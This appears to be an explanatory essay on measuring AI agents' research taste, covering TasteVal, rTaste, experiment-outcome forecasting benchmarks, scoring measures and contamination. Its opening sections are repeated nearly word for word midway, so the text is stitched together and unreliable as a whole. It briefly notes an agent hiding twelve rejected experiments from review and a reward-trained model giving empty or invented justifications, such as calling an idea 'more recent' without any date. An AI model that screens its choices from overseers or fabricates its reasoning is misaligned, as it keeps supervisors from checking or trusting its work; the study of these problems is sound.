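# Measuring an AI researcher's judgment about which experiments are worth running

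## What is research taste, and why measure it in an AI system?

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results, and what to conclude from those results. The term was first used for human researchers and now also applies to AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them search the literature and write and run programs. Suppose such an agent is trying to make a small language model learn faster. It has proposed fifteen experiments, such as removing near-duplicate texts from the training data or changing the size of the model's learning steps, but it has computing time for only one. If it can tell which experiment will teach it most, it may learn from a single run what an agent with worse judgment would need five or six runs to learn.

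### The three parts of research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test in which a model directs a series of experiments on a set problem, divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. In the example, somebody picked the problem by deciding that faster learning in small models deserved attention. The next step is to choose and design an experiment, and a bad design can spoil a good choice. If the agent removes the duplicates and changes the learning steps in the same run, a better score won't show which change helped. The agent then has to interpret the result. A rise of half a point may be a real gain, or it may be a difference that would also appear between two identical runs started from different random numbers. In the second case, the agent can easily spend its next ten runs on an effect that doesn't exist.

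Most tests cover only one of these parts. A test in which a model picks the better of two proposals leaves out interpretation. Broader tests also have gaps. TasteVal provides the problem, so it doesn't test the model's choice of problem. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave agents recent papers on language processing and let them find their own questions, but other models then assessed what the results showed. A good score is evidence about the part that the test covers, but it doesn't show how strongly ability in that part correlates with ability in the others.

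A test of taste also has to separate it from implementation, the work of writing, debugging and running the code. A bug can make a well-chosen experiment look like a badly chosen one, so both Kanke and Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test describe its experiments in words and gave the coding to a separate agent.

### Cheap code and scarce computing time

Implementation used to take up much of a researcher's week. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's own model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic also tests how much each new Claude model can speed up a small training program. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. People set the goal and the scoring method in advance, so the test has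 little to do with taste, but it does show how much easier it has become to run a well-specified experiment.

Anthropic's article says that doing the work now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power, and that staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly calls computing power a gating factor that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. It reports that in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of computing power also grew a lot over that period, so agents don't explain the whole increase.

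A simple formula helps to see what this does to the value of judgment. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. If agents multiply the labour by ten and computing power stays where it is, progress rises by a factor of $10^{0.55}$, or about 3.5. The labour can now produce more ideas than the machines can try. Jaffe and Sherburn treat taste in experiments as a multiplier on computing time, so that a researcher who reaches the same score with half the time has twice the taste. On that reading, doubling taste works like doubling $C$ and speeds progress up by $2^{0.45}$, about 1.37 times. One shouldn't lean on the exact number. The exponents are a modelling choice,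 and Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier is for experiments run one after another on a single chip, whereas $C$ is a company's whole supply.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's article, give a reason to think taste matters less than this. They argue that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On their conservative reading, AI research speeds up even if Claude never acquires good taste, because people concentrate on direction and Claude does the rest. This seems plausible for choosing big problems but less convincing for choosing among fifteen small experiments. Incremental work is full of such choices, and Favaro and Clark themselves describe day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about the next step.

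There is also some direct evidence that agents can run experiments well but choose their approaches badly. Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions and had researchers who wrote the original papers review the output. Both reviewers were impressed that the agents could use hundreds of hours of processor time on real experiments without trouble. But the agents settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, even though Kirgis and colleagues had added a minimum period of exploration after seeing the same problem in trial runs. These two case studies show agents wasting effort on poorly chosen approaches, but they can't establish how common the problem is.

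### How far the labs have delegated the choice

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, seem to have left the largest decisions to people. The "Frontier risk report", published in May 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers February and March. According to Kanke's summary, METR found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

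In September OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also sorted its coding agents' output into the six phases of work listed in Ho's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Taste is used mostly in deciding, designing and analysing. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, but they could still be making many decisions, because picking one experiment out of fifteen takes a sentence and coding it may take thousands of lines.

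Eleven days later Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The number that drew attention, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, was the share of work that Claude leads. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains "AI leads" as a stage after collaboration with people, at which AI makes the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

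The 26% figure is compatible with METR's finding from the spring, despite the apparent conflict, if people assign the projects that Claude leads. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, for example, agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A company could let a model lead a quarter of its work this way while people still chose every problem.

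METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the resulting report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described "signs of life". Outside readers disagree about how much to credit to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic had reason to buy.

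The most recent statement, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The last part follows OpenAI's wording from September so closely that it may just restate the company's account, so I wouldn't count it as a separate finding.

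## What is research taste, and why measure it in an AI system?

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results, and what to conclude from the results afterwards. The term was originally used for human researchers but now also applies to AI agents, which are language models with tools for searching the literature and writing and running programs. Suppose an agent is trying to make a small language model learn faster. It has proposed fifteen candidate experiments, such as removing near-duplicate texts from the training data or changing the size of the model's learning steps, but it has computing time for only one. If it can tell which experiment will teach it most, it may learn from a single run what a poorer judge would need five or six runs to learn.

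### The three parts of research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. In their test, *TasteVal*, a model directs a series of experiments on a set problem. In the example, picking the problem meant deciding that faster learning in small models deserved attention. The agent then has to choose and design an experiment, and a bad design can spoil a good choice. If it removes the duplicates and changes the learning steps in the same run, it can't tell from a better score which change helped. Finally, the agent has to interpret the result. A half-point rise in the score may be a real gain, or it may be the kind of difference that two identical runs show when they start from different random numbers. In the second case, the agent can easily spend its next ten runs on an effect that doesn't exist.

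Most tests cover only one of these parts. A test in which a model picks the better of two proposals doesn't measure interpretation. Broader tests also have gaps. TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test how well the model chooses one. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave agents recent papers on language processing and let them find their own questions, but other models then assessed what the results showed. A good score is evidence about the part a test covers, but whether models that do well on one part also do well on the others is a separate question.

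Taste also has to be measured separately from implementation, the work of writing, debugging and running the code. A bug can make a well-chosen experiment look like a badly chosen one. Both Kanke and Jaffe and Sherburn therefore had the model under test describe its experiments and gave the coding to a separate agent.

### Cheap code and scarce computing time

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. Anthropic also tests each new model on making a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The test shows how much easier it has become to carry out a well-specified experiment, but it has little to do with choosing a direction,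 because people fixed the goal and the score in advance.

Computing power still limits how many experiments a lab can run. According to Anthropic's article, doing the work now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power, and staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown a lot over that period, so agents don't account for the whole increase. The company calls computing power a gating factor that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

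A simple formula helps to see what this does to the value of judgment. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. If agents multiply the labour by ten and computing power stays where it is, progress rises by a factor of $10^{0.55}$, or about 3.5. The labour can now produce more ideas than the machines can try. Jaffe and Sherburn treat taste in experiments as a multiplier on computing time, so that a researcher who reaches the same score with half the time has twice the taste. On that reading, doubling taste works like doubling $C$ and speeds progress up by $2^{0.45}$, about 1.37 times. One shouldn't lean on the exact number. The exponents are a modelling choice,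 and Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier is for experiments run one after another on a single chip, whereas $C$ is a company's whole supply.

Taste may matter less than this. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's article, argue that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On their conservative reading, AI research speeds up even if Claude never acquires good taste, because people concentrate on direction and Claude does the rest. This seems plausible for choosing big problems, but less convincing for choosing among fifteen small experiments. Incremental work is full of such choices, and Favaro and Clark themselves describe day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about the next step.

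Some direct evidence also suggests that agents can carry out research well but choose approaches badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions and had researchers who wrote the original papers review the output. Both reviewers were impressed that the agents could use hundreds of hours of processor time on real experiments without trouble. But the agents settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, even though Kirgis and colleagues had added a minimum period of exploration after seeing the same problem in trial runs. Two case studies can't establish how common this problem is.

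### How far the labs have delegated the choice

People still seem to make the largest decisions at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its "Frontier risk report" in May 2026, covering February and March. According to Kanke's summary, METR found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

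In September OpenAI stated that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also sorted its coding agents' output by kind of work, using the six phases in Ho's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate). Taste applies mostly to deciding, designing and analysing. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, but they could still be making many decisions, because picking one experiment out of fifteen takes a sentence and coding it may take thousands of lines.

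Eleven days later, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how it divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains "AI leads" as a stage at which AI goes beyond collaborating with people and makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

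The 26% figure and METR's finding from the spring can both be true, despite their apparent conflict, if Claude leads projects that people have assigned. In a project that Anthropic published in April, agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A company could have AI lead a quarter of its work this way while people still set the entire research agenda.

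From August to October 2026, METR investigated inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Globaia's summary of the report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with roughly 80% of the speedup due to AI. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described "signs of life". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the report that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Tadepalli draws a weaker conclusion from the same report, putting AI's share of the speedup below half after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic had reason to add.

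The most recent statement is in the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), dated 30 November 2026. It describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The last part is so close to OpenAI's wording from September that it may simply restate the company's account.

So people still appear to set the agenda, but agents make more and more of the choices within a project. Those smaller choices add up. If an agent comes up with fifteen experiments and shows a researcher only the three it ranks highest, nobody reviews its decision to reject the other twelve.

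### What counts as the right judgment

Scoring a judgment requires an answer key, which is the judgment treated as correct. Researchers use three kinds of answer key, and each misses something.

One is the measured result. Somebody runs the candidate experiments, ideally including those the model would have rejected, and compares the outcomes with the model's forecast or choice. Whether a score went up doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it doesn't establish whether the experiment was worth running. Kanke's agents set a threshold for each experiment in advance. Among the experiments that auditors considered sound, 20% of those that passed their threshold still left the question open, and half of those that missed it were informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. Language models made these assessments, so the percentages are rough. An agent could also get a high pass rate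 by proposing experiments with obvious outcomes.

Another method is to have experienced researchers compare proposals and count how often the model agrees with them. TASTE, an August 2026 test, does this with proposals for AI safety research. The method works for proposals that would take months to carry out, but it can't show whether the experts were right. Kanke recounts two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which expert reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. When researchers then carried the ideas out, the models' advantage disappeared.

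A third is the record of what researchers went on to do. A test may have a model pick which of two older papers was cited more, or check whether a model's ideas resemble papers that later had a high impact. Jaffe and Sherburn put most existing tests of research judgment in this backward-looking group. These tests have plenty of material and require no new experiments, but the record doesn't cover ideas that nobody pursued. An idea may be missing because it was bad or because it was out of fashion at the time.

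### Four measures

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the better of two options. A judge that is right on 130 of 200 pairs scores 65%, and guessing gives 50%. A judge can score high and still often miss the best option. For example, 15 candidate experiments make 105 pairs. A judge that gets every pair right except those among the best three experiments, where it guesses, will average almost 99% but find the single best experiment only one time in three.

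Where the judge states probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between each probability $p_i$ and what happened, $o_i$, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A judge who gives 80% to an experiment that succeeds and 30% to one that fails scores $(0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.065$. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. But if only a fifth of experiments succeed, a judge who answers 20% every time scores 0.16 without distinguishing between experiments, so a Brier score means little unless we know how often the event occurs.

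R² does a similar job for predicted sizes, such as how many points a change will add to a score. It compares the squared errors of the predictions with those of a judge who always predicts the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{average})^2}$$

If three experiments add 1, 2 and 3 points and the judge predicted 1, 2 and 2, then R² is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. Perfect predictions give 1, always predicting the average gives 0, and predictions worse than that give a negative number. Some researchers use R² to mean the squared correlation between predictions and results. This version doesn't penalize predictions for being on the wrong scale, so predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points would score a perfect 1 even though each is double the true value.

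That doubling is a failure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities or predicted sizes and what occurs. A judge who gives each of ten experiments a 70% chance is well calibrated if seven succeed and overconfident if four do. Calibration matters for deciding whether any of the fifteen experiments is worth running. It doesn't help with choosing among them, because a judge who gives all fifteen their correct average chance of success is perfectly calibrated but has no preference.

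### Contamination

All of these measures fail if the judge already knows the outcome. A test is contaminated when the model may have seen the answers in training or can look them up. Language models train on text that includes research papers, so a model that picks the better of two published methods may be remembering the reported result.

Test designers have two main defences. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their problems from scratch and required that no solution exist online and that solutions to similar problems not carry over easily. They have kept the problems secret, so outsiders can't inspect them. Kanke used recent papers, which first appeared between 3 August and 24 September 2026, and ran his agents in early October, before much follow-up work could exist. Neither defence works very well when the later record is the answer key, because citations and follow-up studies take years to accumulate,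 and in those years the answers enter the training data of newer models.

### Capabilities research and safety research

The fifteen candidate experiments in the opening example all aim at faster learning, so they are capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems more capable. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, or makes the risk of harm easier to detect. Some work is both. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell.

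The distinction matters because both kinds use the same computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide it. Its illustrative disclosure shows 64% going to capabilities research and 4% to other research, which includes safety work. Each time an agent ranks a list that mixes the two kinds, it makes a similar division on a smaller scale.

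Capabilities experiments are also often easier to score, because many of them produce a number such as a model's error rate. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. Several of their topics concern training more capable models, though one is making models resist hostile prompts. A question such as whether a model conceals its intentions has no agreed numerical measure, so TASTE, which deals with safety proposals, uses the preferences of experts instead.

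## Can models predict how an experiment will turn out?

Forecasting is the easiest part of research taste to check, and it directly affects which experiments are worth running. An agent that could predict the outcomes of most of its fifteen candidate experiments would need to run only the few it was unsure about. In some tests, a model predicts which of two ideas will work better, and in others it predicts a number, such as the score a program will reach after a change.

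### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this kind of forecast. Each item gives a research goal, defined by several standard tests, and describes two methods for reaching it, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The model has to predict which method scored better on more of the tests.

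The pairs come from papers at AI conferences. A language model extracted the methods and scores from each paper and wrote a summary of each method that left out its results. If a paper used an older method only for comparison, the model based the summary on that method's original publication, because authors tend to describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly. Wen and colleagues paired only methods from the same paper, since scores from different papers may reflect different settings. Sixteen students checked the test items against the papers, and over four rounds the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The test set has 1,585 pairs.

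To limit contamination, Wen and colleagues required at least one method in each test pair to have appeared after 1 June 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ends. In their forecasting system, a search agent looks for papers from before that date on similar methods or on components of the new one, and summarises what bears on the comparison. GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning (further training) on 6,000 older pairs with known results, then predicts which method did better. In a trial on 600 pairs without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 53% when it saw summaries of full papers, compared with 39% when it saw only abstracts and 42% with no search.

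The complete system picked the better method in 77% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51% with the same search results, and other leading models of the time did about as well. The scoring rule makes it hard to tell whether this is no better than random guessing, as Wen and colleagues claim. Because models often favour whichever option comes first, each model answered twice, with the order swapped, and got credit only if it chose the right method both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% on average, while one that picked a method at random and chose it in both orders would score 50%. A model may therefore have some ability to predict results and still score only 51% because its answers are inconsistent.

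For a human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing (the study of software that handles human language) made predictions on 45 of the pairs, with five researchers per pair. Each prediction took about nine minutes. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best expert on each topic in hindsight raises the human score to 60%. The experts answered each pair only once, so the system was scored under a stricter rule. Still, the gap is seven pairs, and a judge whose true accuracy was anywhere from about 50% to 78% could easily get 29 out of 45.

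The experts' votes also look close to random. Each expert agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement among conference reviewers, but five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The comparison with experts mostly shows how little they can tell from two summaries in nine minutes, and doesn't show how well somebody would do after a week with the literature.

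Published papers are also a skewed sample, because a paper's own method usually beats the methods it competes with. A model could therefore do well just by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the newer method lost as when it won. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas didn't lead the system to pick them either. They then tested 289 other superficial differences suggested by a language model, such as one idea being more specialised. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the difference pointed to the winner and 69% on the rest. Such cues seem to help the system a little, but it does fairly well without them.

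A tougher test used 35 unpublished ideas for new ways of prompting language models. About half came from a language model and the rest from researchers, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to beat. Removing ties left 33 pairs, and the system correctly predicted the better method in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is only weak evidence that the system's skill extends to unpublished ideas.

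Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested whether a much smaller model could learn the same skill in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked methods on public benchmarks. Each pair concerns a single benchmark, and a model again has to answer correctly in both orders. Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning.

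The 77% accuracy does not measure how well the model forecasts future results, because Mule and colleagues drew their training and test ideas from the same years, and many of the results were public before the models were trained. They also built 705 pairs from benchmarks outside language processing, with results from 2024 or later. On these, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The new pairs included near-ties, which the original test set had left out, so the unfamiliar fields may not explain the whole drop. On a 1,750-pair set from Wen and colleagues, the best version of the small model reached 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, but the fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned system's 77%.

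### Predicting the size of a change

One idea can beat another without either being worth the computing time. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) therefore asked five models for numerical predictions. The researchers used eight tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past data-science competitions, such as recognising dog breeds in photographs or estimating taxi fares. For each task, they started from a working program that would have placed around the middle of the competition.

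A model proposed four changes to the program and carried them out, then proposed two further changes to each of the four new versions. Three models each did this on all eight tasks, producing 288 ideas. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that the outcomes would include both gains and losses. These changes had to be ones a competent researcher might suggest in good faith, with no deliberate bugs. After failed runs and unusable predictions were excluded, 269 ideas remained.

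Each forecaster saw the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code. It then predicted the new score. Scores on different tasks aren't comparable, because an error of 0.01 is trivial for a taxi fare in dollars and can be large on a scale from 0 to 1. Bansal and colleagues put all changes on one scale:

$$\text{normalised change} = \pm\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\sigma}$$

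Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task, and the sign is chosen so that a positive number always means an improvement. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 on some task and an idea cuts the error from 0.40 to 0.35, the normalised change is +1. Predicted changes are divided by the same $\sigma$.

| Forecaster | R² | Slope of predicted on actual change | Average actual change when the forecast is +1σ | Direction right |
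|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.8σ | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.7σ | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.7σ | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.7σ | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.6σ | 69% |

R² here is the squared correlation, which ignores scale. By this measure the best model accounts for about half of the variation in outcomes, and the two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, account for much less. (Bansal and colleagues also estimate what a given R² is worth to someone choosing among ideas, which is a separate question.)

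The slope is meant to show whether the forecasts have the right size. Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual ones and found slopes well below 1 for every model. They conclude that all the models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. That conclusion is misleading for anyone who wants to use the forecasts. Suppose the actual change is $s + n$, where $s$ is the part that a forecaster could foresee and $n$ is luck unrelated to it. The best possible forecast is $s$, and its slope is

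$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(n)} = R^2$$

A forecaster who predicts half of the variation (an R² of 0.5) and makes no systematic error has a slope of 0.5. All five models have slopes above their R², so their forecasts are too spread out for how much of the variation the models can predict.

Dividing R² by the slope gives the slope of the reverse regression, which is the actual change to expect per unit of predicted change. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1σ, the real improvement averages about 0.8σ. The models do miss many of the big changes, as Bansal and colleagues found, but someone using a forecast to decide whether to run an experiment should usually shrink it a little.

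Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each task has only about 34 ideas, so one or two very large score changes can greatly affect R². One such change occurred in a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input for whether the giver's username was known, which presumably reveals that somebody gave a pizza. The score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ, and Kimi K3 a fall of 0.54σ.

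The best model also made some wrong predictions. GPT-6 Astra was asked for a change that would hurt the dog-breed score, and it suggested a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps a classifier's weights small. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1σ.

Two features of the design probably make the forecasts look better than they would be in an agent's normal work. Half of the ideas were meant to fail, and telling those from good ideas may be easier than telling apart fifteen ideas that were all meant to succeed. The competitions are also old and public, so the models may have read about what worked in them. But each idea ran only once, so some of the variation that the models failed to predict must be chance differences between runs, and Bansal and colleagues don't know how high a perfect forecaster would score.

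Bansal and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The outcome usually depended little on which model wrote the code. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them. They also tested whether models were too optimistic about their own proposals, by comparing each model's forecasts for its own ideas with the other models' forecasts for the same ideas, after adjusting for each model's general optimism. The average difference was 0.01σ (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ), so these forecasts showed no sign of self-preference. The test covers numerical predictions but not what a model would choose to run.

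More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. More reasoning made little difference for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

### Predicting the next result in a research project

An agent in the middle of a project has more evidence to predict from, because it has seen the results of its earlier experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasts under these conditions, using 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four of the TasteVal tasks. People proposed some of the experiments, and models proposed the others. The forecaster read the task and a description of the experiment, could look up the run's earlier experiments and their scores, and predicted the next score. Because the tasks are secret, the models can't have read about them.

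The error measure compares each miss with how much the scores had been moving:

$$\text{scaled error} = \frac{|\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between consecutive earlier scores}}$$

Suppose the earlier scores were 3.0, 2.8 and 2.9. They moved by 0.2 and 0.1, so the average change is 0.15, and a forecast that misses by 0.06 has a scaled error of 0.4. Jaffe and Sherburn cap each error at 2 so that a few very large misses don't dominate the average. They average the errors within each task, then across tasks.

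A forecaster who repeats the last score has an error of 0.608, and one who repeats the best score so far has an error of 0.561. Both are well below 1, which suggests that scores tend to move less as a run goes on. Perfect forecasts are impossible because the same experiment doesn't always give the same score. To measure this variation, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random starting numbers. Even a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average would have an error of about 0.211. The lowest achievable error is somewhat higher, because the reruns leave out differences in how the coding agent might carry out the same description.

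Progress towards that limit has been slow. The models' error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and models have closed half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the noise limit. Repeating the best score is the better of the two simple rules, and models have closed about 43% of the gap between its error and the limit. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the first gap around October 2030. Their curve assumes that the error will reach the limit, so the date is less certain than their interval of October 2029 to December 2031 suggests.

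### Why direction is easier than size

In Bansal and colleagues' results, Opus 5.5 gets the direction right 82% of the time but accounts for only half of the variation in size. Much of this contrast is arithmetic. If predicted and actual changes both follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation $r$, they have the same sign with probability

$$P(\text{same sign}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

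For an R² of 0.49, which is a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives 75%. For Kimi K3, with an R² of 0.13, it gives 62%. So a forecaster with only a modest ability to predict the sizes of changes will still get most directions right. The models did five to eight percentage points better than the formula, probably because real changes don't follow a bell curve. Most ideas barely moved the score and a few moved it a lot. Those few largely determine R², but every idea counts equally toward the share of correct directions.

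It's also easier to predict whether a change will help than by how much. Fable 5.1 suggested giving the taxi-fare program each trip's distance from the airports. Anyone who knows that airport trips have unusual fares would expect this to help, but the size of the gain depends on how many trips involve an airport and how much of the fare pattern the program has already learned. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 0.18σ and Kimi K3 predicted 0.36σ; the actual gain was 0.43σ. Another suggestion, for the leaf task, was to train the program to be less confident in its answers. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted that this would lower the score, but it expected a drop of 0.31σ and the actual drop was 1.16σ.

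Such details are partly visible in the code and data. When Bansal and colleagues hid the code change and showed only the idea, R² fell for the three strongest models. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences were within the margin of error.

The models' accuracy of 69% to 82% was better than they would have achieved by always predicting a decline, which would have been right at most about 57% of the time. That baseline comes from the success rates that Bansal and colleagues report for each group of ideas, which imply that about 43% of all the ideas improved the score. Every model was more accurate still on changes of at least 0.25σ. The direction of smaller changes may depend on how the data happened to be divided between training and testing.

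Mule and colleagues' fine-tuned model showed a similar pattern. It was right on 71% of pairs whose scores were about one standard deviation apart and on 85% of pairs about two or three apart. But GPT-5 was no better on wide gaps than narrow ones, so a large difference doesn't help a forecaster who can't identify its cause.

### What training on past outcomes adds

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 from about 51% to 77% on Wen and colleagues' test, far more than any choice of prompt did. Mule and colleagues' small model rose further, from 20% to 77%, partly because its answers became more consistent. The original model scored below the 25% expected from independent coin tosses because it so often changed its answer when the two ideas swapped places. After training, it gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time.

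The training seems to draw on knowledge the model already has. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the older GPT-3.5 on the same 6,000 pairs, and it improved only from 45% to 54%. They suspect that it lacked both the reasoning ability and the recent knowledge of the field that GPT-4.1 had. The small gain also suggests that the pairs contain no simple giveaway that any model could learn.

A model can forecast better without giving better explicit reasoning. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write out an argument before answering, using arguments of its own that had led to correct answers. Its accuracy was 48%, slightly worse than with no training. Mule and colleagues rewarded their model for correct answers and let it find its own arguments, and its accuracy reached 71%. But some versions of the model gave poor arguments. One stopped giving reasons partway through training, and when Mule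 and colleagues penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another called an idea "more recent" when neither description contained a date. A supervisor learns little from such explanations about why a forecast was right.

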